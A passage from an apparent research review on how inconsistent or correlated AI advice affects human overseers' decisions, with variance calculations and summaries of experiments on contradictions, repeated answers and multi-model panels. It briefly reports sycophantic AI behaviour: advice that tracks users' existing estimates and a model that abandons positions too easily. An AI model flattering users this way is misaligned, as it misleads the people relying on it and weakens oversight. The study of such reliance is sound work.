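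Most of this evidence comes from lay people making hypothetical choices, with no responsibility for the outcome. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot advisers in military ethical decisions, comes closer to a working setting. It found that the robots influenced moral judgments as effectively as human advisers, even after people had worked with them for a long time. These shifts in judgment were temporary, and people often returned towards their initial preferences after hearing a different view, but an overseer who asks only once before signing off may never hear one.

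Moral dilemmas also have no agreed right answer, so we can't tell from these experiments whether people relied too much on the advice or were reasonably persuaded by it. But the experiments show that the answer someone happens to see can change their decision.

### How variation passes from advice to decisions

In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed a dilemma with a language model and then wrote advice about it. Their advice resembled the messages in their own conversation more than those in another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. Advice from people who used the same model did not become more alike. This suggests that differences between conversations carry over into what people write, but some of the resemblance may come from the users, who also shape their conversations.

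For numerical estimates, the formula used earlier to find the best weight on advice also shows how much variation gets through. If several people estimate the same quantity, each gives the AI's advice a weight of w, and their own estimates vary independently of the advice, the variance of their final estimates is:

variance = (1 − w)² × own variance + w² × advice variance

The variance has no third term because the covariance of independent quantities is zero. If the standard deviation is 10 for people's own estimates and 6 for the advice, and the weight is 0.5, the variance is 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 36 = 34, which gives a standard deviation of 5.8. If everyone gets the same advice, only the first term remains and the standard deviation is 5.0. With no advice, it is 10.

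In this example, people's answers are still much more consistent with inconsistent advice than with no advice, because each final answer keeps half of the person's own variation and adds half of the AI's. At a weight of 0.5, people would end up further apart than they started only if the advice had a standard deviation above 17.3.

The AI's inconsistency matters more when people rely on it more:

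| Weight on advice | Standard deviation with steady advice | Standard deviation with varying advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 6.0 |

At a weight of 0.3, the AI's inconsistency is barely noticeable. At a weight of 1, every difference between people comes from the AI.

The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no judgments. Suppose half of a chatbot's users got one kind of answer to the bridge dilemma and half got the other, and 63% of one group and 25% of the other approved, as in the trolley experiment. The advice would then explain about 15% of the variance in their judgments, and the rest would come from disagreement among people who got the same kind of answer.

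The main example assumes that the advice is independent of people's own estimates, which is a strong assumption. A sycophantic AI gives higher estimates to people who already hold higher ones, so the two are positively correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation of people's final estimates rises from 5.8 to 7.0, so the advice removes less of the disagreement.

### Steady advice can spread one error

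Consistent decisions can still be inaccurate. The usual measure that combines consistency and accuracy is the mean squared error. It equals the squared bias plus the variance, where bias is the average error and variance measures how far estimates scatter around their own average.

The table below uses the numbers from the example and assumes that people's own estimates are right on average. The last column shows the error in the average of 25 people's final estimates, where each person who gets varying advice sees a separate answer.

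| Advice | Standard deviation | Mean squared error, one person | Mean squared error, average of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | 4 |
| Steady and correct | 5.0 | 25 | 1 |
| Varying, correct on average | 5.8 | 34 | 1.4 |
| Steady, always 8 too high | 5.0 | 41 | 17 |
| Varying, 8 too high on average | 5.8 | 50 | 17.4 |

Advice that is always 8 too high leads to more consistent but less accurate decisions than advice that is right on average but varies with a standard deviation of 6. For one person, a constant error reduces accuracy as much as random variation with a standard deviation of the same size, so the constant advice is better only if its error is below 6.

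The difference is much larger for a group. Random errors mostly cancel out when people pool their estimates, but an error that everyone took from the same AI does not. After biased advice, the average of 25 people's estimates is further from the truth than it would have been without advice, even though each person's own estimate is more accurate.

Participants in a hiring experiment took on an AI's bias. According to HCAMag's trade article *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, they chose equally qualified white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a severely biased AI, they picked the candidates it favored about 90% of the time. Himmelreich raises a similar worry about moral advice and suggests that a moral view every model recommends by default might be more worrying than one a model reaches by reasoning.

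### House prices and human inconsistency

In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) tested whether steady machine advice makes people more consistent. They asked 643 lay people in the US to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments and then review their estimates. One group reviewed them alone, while another saw a simple statistical model's predictions, which were the same for everyone.

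| | Review alone | Review with machine advice |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates revised | 29% | 67% |
| Fall in average distance from the group's mean estimate | $2,000 | $122,000 |
| Fall in average error | $8,000 | $105,000 |

These results fit the formula well. People moved towards a common number, so their estimates converged. The number was also fairly accurate, so their errors fell. Participants had tended to underestimate prices, so the advice could correct that bias as well as reduce the scatter. But no group received varying advice, so the experiment tests only the effect of steady advice.

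It also shows that a single weight can mislead when people rely on advice unevenly. Participants left about 33% of their estimates unchanged, changed about 31% to match the advice exactly, and moved most of the rest only part of the way. Suppose a third of people ignore the advice, a third copy it and a third go halfway. The average weight is still 0.5, but the standard deviation in the earlier example rises from 5.0 to 6.5 with steady advice and from 5.8 to 7.5 with varying advice. Even when the AI is perfectly consistent, people's estimates stay further apart than they would if everyone gave the advice the same weight.

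With worse advice, the benefit can disappear. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' pilot study on predicting criminal risk, advice that was right only 58% of the time did not significantly change people's consistency. It increased agreement on some cases and reduced it on others, typically where people had started out right and wrong advice led some of them to switch. For example, if 80% of people are right at first and half of those switch to the AI's wrong answer, the chance that two people agree drops from 68% to 52%.

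Professionals such as estate agents may gain less from this advice because, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out, they may already be much more accurate than the study's participants.

### Can noise offset bias?

In the formula above, random variation never helps: biased advice that also varies is worse than biased advice that doesn't. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, reached a different result with a computer simulation. Four simulated officers patrol an area with 1,000 residents and decide whether to detain the people they meet. An officer starts with a belief z, between 0 and 1, that a resident is guilty. Advice changes it to:

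new belief = z^β + noise

The officer detains the resident if the new belief is at least 0.5. A β of 1 is neutral, a lower value pushes officers towards detaining people, and a higher value pushes them away from it. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied treat algorithmic advice as free of noise and human advice as noisy. They acknowledge that modern AI can vary too, so a chatbot that gives different answers may be closer to the human adviser in their comparison.

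Noise moved the number of detentions back towards the level under neutral advice because a yes-or-no decision has a threshold. If initial beliefs (z) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a β of 0.25 without noise leads officers to detain anyone for whom z is at least 0.0625, or 94% of the people they meet. Most beliefs are then above the threshold, so random shifts move more of them below it than above it. With the largest amount of noise in the simulation, officers detain about 80% of people, compared with 50% under neutral advice.

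Weakening a bias doesn't always reduce errors, though. In the simulation, 90% of residents are guilty and officers' initial beliefs are unrelated to guilt, so detaining almost everyone is fairly accurate. Under these assumptions, noise raises the share of wrong decisions from 15% to 26% when β is 0.25, because officers release more guilty people. When β is 2 and the advice favours release, noise lowers the share from 67% to 63%. Whether noise helps therefore depends on which way the advice leans and what the right decisions are. The simulated officers also follow a fixed rule, so the model can't show how real people would respond to varying advice.

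Noisier advice did not make the total number of detentions vary more between runs, because random differences averaged out over many encounters. This result is compatible with the variance formula, which applies to several people judging the same case. A manager who watches only monthly totals could therefore see a stable approval rate while two applicants with identical files get opposite decisions.

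## What do people do when they notice that an AI contradicts itself?

When someone sees two answers that conflict, or an explanation that doesn't support its own conclusion, they know that something is wrong. They might then check more carefully, and reject more of the AI's wrong answers while still accepting the right ones. Or they might trust the AI less in general, and reject more of its answers whether right or wrong. Only the first reaction shows better judgement, but most experiments on visible inconsistency mainly measure how far reliance falls.

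### Two or three answers to one question

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people online which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The right answer was the United Kingdom, which only about 20% of people in a pilot study knew or could guess. Participants gave an answer, then read one, two or three passages that they knew an AI had written. Some passages named the UK and others Germany. Participants then answered three questions about the content, including which country had the most laureates, without being able to look anything up.

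The table shows how many people switched to the AI's answer after starting with a different one. When three passages conflicted, the AI's answer is the one that two of them gave. The table omits groups that read two conflicting passages, since neither answer had a majority.

| | One passage, or several that agreed | Three passages that conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong at first, AI's answer right | 36 of 38 (95%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |
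| Person right at first, AI's answer wrong | 18 of 19 (95%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Total | 54 of 57 (95%) | 38 of 54 (70%) |

Conflict made people less likely to switch, but by almost the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest that conflicting passages could encourage people to examine AI output critically. People in their experiment did rely on the AI less, but there was no sign that they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With so few people, though, the experiment could have missed a real difference. For example, 11 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 86%.

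Even the overall drop is less certain than it looks. The 54 who switched include 14 of the 15 people who read only one passage. Among people who read three passages, 19 of 21 switched when all three agreed, and 38 of 54 switched when they conflicted. That difference is not statistically significant.

Readers who didn't know the answer also had little way to tell which passage was better. Lee and colleagues had edited a right and a wrong answer from GPT-3.5 so that their details matched, with British universities in one and German universities in the other. Some participants said they chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or the one that fitted what they already knew, which could also affect what people do when they keep asking. Others counted how often an answer appeared, and one felt confident because Germany "came out twice". Real answers that conflict may differ more in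 quality, which would give a careful reader a better chance of choosing the right one.

After statistical adjustment, participants who saw a conflict rated the AI's capacity about 0.16 standard deviations lower and scored about 0.13 standard deviations higher on the three questions. The two groups' raw scores were similar, and the difference appeared only after the team adjusted for factors such as the share of passages that were correct. Scores rose steeply with that share, so they partly reflect which passages people happened to read and not just how well they read them. The benefit was clear with two passages but not with three, perhaps because three are harder to compare and people are tempted to side with the majority.

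Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than about 90% of the time and two when it is less reliable. They estimated this threshold by resampling their data to imitate models of different accuracy, so it depends on a single question about Nobel prizes and on groups of 18 people.

### Contradictions inside an explanation

An AI can also contradict itself within one answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions, each with a response from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. Some responses included an explanation, and three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contain a contradiction. For example, one response put more than two thirds of South America's population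 in Brazil, but then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and about 73% of the time when there was no explanation. When the explanation contradicted itself, they still agreed 69.7% of the time, even though the text in front of them contained the facts to refute the answer. The contradictions therefore seem to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect without making people much more suspicious than they were of an answer with no explanation.

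This experiment can't show whether contradictions improve judgement, because none of the AI's correct answers contained one. Kim and colleagues also didn't assign the contradictions at random. The contradictions appeared in the answers to three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. In all three answers, the supporting facts were correct and the conclusion was wrong, so a reader who noticed the mismatch could find the right answer as well as a reason for doubt.

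In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) report a study with 604 participants. They wrote four versions of each AI response, pairing both a right and a wrong answer with either a consistent or a contradictory explanation. In one version, the AI, Theta, correctly said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but added that the area has a complete ban on diving.

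Participants agreed with 85% of consistent responses and 62% of contradictory ones. This 23-point drop is good evidence that contradictions reduce reliance, since the same questions appeared in every version. Whether the answer was right made no clear difference. Participants agreed with 71% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, probably because people's intuitions on these questions tend to be mistaken. Chen and colleagues report that contradictions affected accuracy too, but in their main analysis they assumed that contradictions affect reliance on right and wrong answers equally, so that analysis can't show whether people became more selective.

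Some participants first watched a five-minute video about language models. Those whose video presented the models as machines reacted most strongly to contradictions, with agreement falling from 87% to 57%. The videos had no detectable effect on overall reliance, so a short explanation of how these systems work may make people more alert to contradictions without reducing their general reliance on AI advice.

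These effects depend on people noticing the contradiction. The responses in Kim and colleagues' experiment were under 180 words long and needed no specialist knowledge. The researchers warn that contradictions may have little effect in long or technical text, which is what many overseers have to review.

### When an answer changes during a conversation

Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them.

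Participants who noticed a contradiction, either within a response or between two responses, often asked follow-up questions. One wanted to know whether Tesla introduced its first car before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The conflict led the participant to check individual facts over three more rounds and reach the right answer, which is the kind of careful work that defenders of inconsistent answers hope for.

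More questioning didn't usually change participants' answers, though. In a second round, the researchers suggested prompts such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. Participants gave the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some became more confident because ChatGPT repeated its answer, and others became less confident because it changed its answer. The study had 16 participants, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that asking again can change people's confidence more often than their decisions.

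People don't always see a changed answer as a fault. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), a study of sycophantic chatbots, one participant thought it was fine for an AI to adjust its position if the user had valid arguments. That view is reasonable if the adviser changes position only for good reasons, but it is riskier with a model that gives in too easily, as Gemma did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments.

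### Ten answers at once

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) made the variation much easier to notice. They recruited 19 people at their university, nearly all of them graduate students, and assigned each person one of four questions. Each participant saw a single GPT-4 answer, a set of ten answers, and another set of ten with similar sentences highlighted in matching colours. After each display, participants filled in questionnaires about trust, mental effort and how human the AI seemed.

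None of these scores differed significantly between the three displays. With 19 participants, the study could have detected only large effects, so this is weak evidence that seeing variation leaves trust unchanged. In the interviews, participants drew opposite conclusions from what they saw, which may also explain why the average scores were similar.

Several participants took disagreement among the answers as a warning. One said that a single answer was easier to trust, and that many different answers showed the model had no idea what it was talking about. But another thought the varied answers showed how much the model knew, "whether some of the facts are true or not". A third said variety increased their trust because they could always find something they approved of. Participants who saw ten similar answers often felt reassured, and one said they wouldn't check Google if the main answer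 stayed the same.

Reactions also depended on the question. People seemed to welcome variation more in advice about work-life balance, where several suggestions can all be good, than in answers to a logic puzzle with one solution.

The puzzle shows why counting answers is risky. It asked which of three girls has an elder brother, and said that one of them, Keira, is the oldest child in her family. In one set of ten answers, eight began by naming Keira, who can't have an elder brother, and two began with Clarissa, the right answer. Two of the eight went on to give reasoning that Clarissa has an elder brother, contradicting their own first sentence. A reader who went with the most common opening would have been wrong, but could have found the right answer by working through the reasoning. Swoopes and colleagues raise the same concern more generally, asking what happens if a model produces the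 wrong answer more often than the right one.

### What does repeated experience teach?

People who use an AI for months might learn how much to rely on it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a short version of this process. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. Depending on the participant, the assistant was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

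The table shows how often the assistant persuaded participants in that last conversation. In the first two experiments, the last question was one participants were unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer.

| Last question and feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
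|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, told the correct answer each time | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and right, told the correct answer each time | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and right, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People learned from the assistant's record only when someone told them the correct answers. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The third experiment is the strongest evidence for this because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times.

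Participants without feedback could still detect some errors. In the first conversation of the second experiment, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded 88% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 54% when it argued for a falsehood. Afterwards, participants correctly judged that the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes than the other two. But they relied on all three equally in the last conversation. People can apparently reject a particular claim without becoming warier of the adviser who made it. If they respond to contradictions in the same way, noticing one may help them reject that answer without making them more careful about later ones.

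These participants were mostly psychology students with nothing at stake. Professionals might be more careful, although students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Many overseers also work without quick feedback. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether an approval was a mistake, and never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

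In 4% of conversations with AI assistants, the assistant abandoned the position it had been instructed to defend. The rate rose from 0.8% in first conversations to 9% in fifth ones. Among participants who had disagreed with the assistant at the start, only 8% adopted its original position after it backed down, compared with 71% when it didn't. Ignoring the original position was wise in this setting, because the assistant had been arguing for a falsehood in all but one of these cases. Elsewhere, a reversal is weaker evidence that the original position was false, because models also abandon right answers.

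Jones and colleagues varied how often the assistant was right but not how consistent its answers were, and an assistant that is always wrong is perfectly consistent. No published experiment appears to vary an adviser's consistency over repeated use while holding its accuracy fixed. The closest is *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), which separated an adviser's accuracy from how often it agreed with the participant. An accurate adviser could disagree often if most of its disagreements came when the participant was wrong.

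An experiment on steadiness would have to ask the same questions more than once. Suppose two advisers are each right 70% of the time on 100 yes-or-no questions. The steady one always repeats its answer, while the unsteady one has a fresh 70% chance of being right each time. Someone who asks each question once can't tell them apart, even with perfect feedback. The difference appears only when they ask twice:

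| | Steady adviser | Unsteady adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 70 | 49 |
| One right answer and one wrong | 0 | 42 |
| Wrong both times | 30 | 9 |
| Share of matching pairs that are right | 70% | 84% |

The two advisers are equally accurate, but the unsteady one looks worse because it contradicts itself on 42 questions. Those contradictions help show which questions need checking, while the steady adviser gives no warning of its 30 errors. It would therefore be a mistake to trust the unsteady adviser less on every question. The experiments above suggest that people might do this, since visible conflict lowers their opinion of an AI, but none of the experiments tests it directly. Real models fall between these two extremes, because only some of their errors recur every time the same question is asked.

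### Lower reliance or better judgement?

The evidence shows that people rely less on an AI when they see its answers conflict, but it doesn't yet show that seeing the conflict helps them work out which answer is right. Lee and colleagues found that reliance fell nearly equally for right and wrong answers, Kim and colleagues could test only wrong answers, and Chen and colleagues' main analysis didn't separate the two. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) similarly reports that disagreement within a panel of separate AI advisers can reduce reliance on the majority without making decisions more accurate.

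Deliberately showing people both sides of a claim has had similarly limited results. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 online workers checked factual claims. Those who read an AI explanation relied on it too much when it was wrong. Showing workers one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false reduced this over-reliance, but these workers did not do significantly better than those using a search engine.

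In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources did more to help people judge answers. When the AI, called Theta, gave no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%. The links were real and mostly accurate, and people could check the answer against them, whereas a second AI answer often gives people only another claim.

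Relying less on an AI can still improve decisions if people do so on the right questions. In Cicek and colleagues' test of GPT-5 mini, about 16% of answers were wrong on hypotheses where all ten runs agreed, compared with roughly 46% where the runs disagreed. Even someone who can't judge the content can therefore benefit from being more cautious when answers conflict.

How much people benefit from noticing a contradiction depends on who is right when they disagree with the AI. Suppose an overseer disagrees with the AI's most common answer on 30 yes-or-no questions where its answers visibly conflict. The overseer would have switched to the AI's answer 95% of the time without the conflict but switches only 70% of the time with it, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment. If the AI's most common answer is right on 12 of the 30, the extra caution avoids 4.5 errors and causes 3, for a net gain of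 1.5 correct decisions. If it is right on 18, there is a net loss of 1.5. The gains and losses are equal when it is right on 15, or half.

When an AI's answers conflict, an overseer who knows the subject well is more likely to benefit from using their own judgment. A lay person using a strong model may be better off following the answer it gives most often. Looking for conflicts won't help either of them catch errors that the model repeats every time.

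## How much should agreement between several AI answers count?

Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78% of the time. All three are wrong in 0.3³ = 2.7% of cases, so when they all agree, the answer is right 34.3 / (34.3 + 2.7) = 93% of the time.

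If the three advisers always make the same errors, they always agree, and a unanimous answer is right 70% of the time, the same as a single answer. Real advisers fall between this case and full independence. The table assumes that the three give one shared answer on some fraction of the questions and answer independently on the rest. That fraction is also the correlation between any two advisers' errors.

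| Correlation between errors | All three agree | Unanimous answer is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 93% | 78% |
| 0.25 | 53% | 82% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 76% | 74% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 70% |

As AI advisers share more errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If an overseer's three models nearly always agree, they may all be excellent or they may be making the same mistakes.

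When advisers are independent and equally accurate, each "yes" cancels one "no", so only the margin counts. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, the majority in a two-to-one or three-to-two split is also right 70% of the time. In a panel of five, the majority is right 93% of the time when the vote is four to one, and 98.6% of the time when it is unanimous.

### Asking one model again

Repeated answers from one model are not independent opinions, because the chance of a right answer depends on the question. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a 10% chance on the other 20. One answer is right 74% of the time. An answer that three runs agree on is right 80% of the time, and the figure is still 80% when ten runs agree, because the model is usually wrong on those 20 questions.

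Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often a model's unanimous answers are wrong. They collected eight answers to each of a set of medical exam questions from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. All eight answers matched on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. If eight independent advisers were each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, about 0.1% of their unanimous answers would be wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the model's unanimous answers were wrong.

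The researchers learned more from giving the model counter-evidence than from repeating the question. When they gave it documents that contradicted its unanimous answer, it changed 14% to 26.5% of its wrong answers, depending on the test, and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. An answer that the model keeps after such a challenge is more likely to be right, although the model also kept most of its wrong answers.

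Larger models can also repeat their errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which students put graduate-level science questions to GPT-4.1 and smaller versions of it 50 times each. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. When GPT-4.1-mini reasoned step by step, 28% of its consistent answers were wrong. These error rates are a poor guide to current systems because the models date from 2025 and a few of the questions may have had faulty answer keys.

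Some of the agreement in Ding's data came from the order of the multiple-choice options. In a separate test of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content under every ordering for only 56% of the questions. Reordering the options is therefore a better check than repeating the question exactly, because it can expose agreement that has nothing to do with the subject.

### Asking a different model

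A second model could have different weaknesses, so its agreement should count for more. How much more depends on how often both models are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write this as:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and r is the correlation between their errors. The first term is what chance alone would produce, and the second is the excess from shared errors.

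In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two AI responses was better, in 400 pairs with a known preferred response. The models were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With that correlation and error rates of 8%, the formula gives a 4.8% chance that two models are both wrong, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. Agreement between the two therefore lowers the risk of error from 8% to 5.1%, whereas with independent errors it would lower the risk to 0.75%.

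For larger panels, researchers often convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent advisers:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The three models in Hossain and colleagues' test were worth about 1.4 independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6 (1 divided by 0.39). All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and their shared answer was right on 90.9% of those. Unanimous answers from independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

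In Kohli's test, the "right" answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose, and people often read the sentences in different ways. Some of the shared errors may therefore be readings that the models share and most people don't. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found a similar pattern when three models classified students' difficulties in 100 items of maths tutoring dialogue. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. An overseer who has to apply a human standard can't replace it with agreement between models.

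A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In a second test by Hossain and colleagues, on harder judgements about safety, the three models were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority was right 68% of the time. However, someone can only beat a panel by using the best model if they know beforehand which one it is.

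Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while picking wrong options at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

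Gorbett and colleagues show why lower correlation may not make much difference. They tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another kind, the different-family pairs did slightly worse. The models' own error rates mattered as much as the correlation, so a more accurate second model may be a better choice than a less correlated one.

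Combining strong and weak models involves the same trade-off. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored 93.3% by themselves.

Although models share errors, they rarely all miss the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found no question that all 52 models missed among 130 graduate-level science questions, though in a maths test all 17 models missed the same 5.2% of problems. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. A wide panel is therefore quite likely to include the right answer, and an overseer who reads the minority's reasons may find it when the majority is wrong.

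Someone who doesn't know the answer can still detect one kind of shared error. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both claims, both models must be wrong about one of them. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. It missed the rest because at least one model consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers didn't contradict each other.

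### How people respond to a panel of AIs

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether people can make use of several AI opinions. Each of 348 online workers in Japan made 50 yes-or-no predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to see their partner again. Participants answered before and after reading advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was a simple decision tree that got exactly 35 of the 50 cases right, and GPT-4o wrote its explanations. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

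The comparison of panel sizes covered 260 of the participants. In two of the three tasks, those with three AIs did better than those with one. Their average accuracy on the income task was 73.7%, compared with 70.6% for those with one AI, and their median accuracy on the dating task was 68%, compared with 64%. Participants with five AIs did not do significantly better than those with one in any task. Each group had only about 30 people, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit from five AIs.

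If five advisers were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right 84% of the time, much more often than participants were. The decision trees probably shared errors because they all learned from the same 500 cases, but participants also used the advice unevenly. The table shows what participants did when their first answer differed from a single AI's answer or from the majority of three AIs.

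| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a single AI's answer | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Switched to a unanimous panel's answer | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Switched to a split panel's majority answer | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Adopted correct advice from a unanimous panel | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Adopted correct advice from a split panel | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Kept a correct first answer against a unanimous panel | 21% | 42% | 32% |
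| Kept a correct first answer against a split panel | 60% | 75% | 65% |

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that unanimity led to over-reliance, because people gave up most of their correct first answers. But anyone who sensibly trusts unanimous panels more will also follow them more often when they are wrong. If a unanimous panel is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, someone who always switches to its answer will be right 80 times but will give up all 20 of their own correct answers. Final accuracy after a disagreement is a fairer test. In the income task, participants were right 57% of the time after disagreeing with a unanimous panel and 51% after disagreeing with a split one. The other two tasks showed no significant difference. People clearly responded to agreement, but there is little sign that they used it to judge when their own answer was better.

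Participants also switched to a split panel's majority less often than to a lone AI, although the two deserve equal weight if the advisers are independent and equally accurate. Some of this caution may have been justified, because the researchers did not assign agreement at random and the panels probably split on harder cases. Split panels of three were still useful, since participants' final answers to those cases were more accurate than their first ones in all three tasks.

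When people disagreed with the majority of a five-AI panel, they switched their answers less often if even one AI dissented from that majority. In the reoffending task, they switched in 67% of disagreements when the panel was unanimous, 38% when it split four to one and 21% when it split three to two. The figures for the dating task were 65%, 42% and 28%. After three-to-two splits, final answers were no more accurate than first ones. Confidence rose after unanimous advice in every task and fell when panels split two to one or three to two.

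People may follow a unanimous panel because they take agreement as evidence, or because they feel pressure to conform. One participant wrote that when the AIs formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along", but such feelings seem to have been unusual, since average ratings of pressure from the AIs were below 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba also tried giving the AIs names, photographs and a conversational tone with another 88 people, and found no significant difference in reliance or accuracy.

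### Second opinions

A second opinion is the smallest possible panel, and an organisation could easily add one to its review process. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested the effect of second opinions in *Does More Advice Help?*, which reports three experiments with online workers in the US. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them. They did not give an answer before seeing the advice, so the figures for over-reliance include mistakes they would have made without it.

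In the first experiment, 428 people saw either the AI's advice alone or the advice with a second opinion from another worker. These opinions came from groups of workers who had agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews. Opinions from all three groups reduced over-reliance and raised under-reliance, but none significantly changed overall accuracy. Those from the 77% group reduced over-reliance by 12 percentage points and raised under-reliance by 6.

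The smaller rise can still do more harm than the larger one does good, because the AI was right in 75% of cases. The expected change is 0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6, a loss of 1.5 percentage points. If the two effects stayed the same, second opinions would improve decisions only when the AI was right in fewer than two thirds of cases.

The quality of the second opinions also explains why they did not help more. Based on the agreement rates Lu and colleagues report, the workers who usually agreed with the AI were right about 72% of the time. When one of them disagreed with the AI, the AI was still right 57% of the time. The workers who disagreed most were right only 42% of the time, and when they disagreed with the AI, it was right 74% of the time, almost the same as its usual 75%. Their disagreement therefore gave almost no indication of whether the AI was wrong, yet it reduced people's reliance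 on the AI the most.

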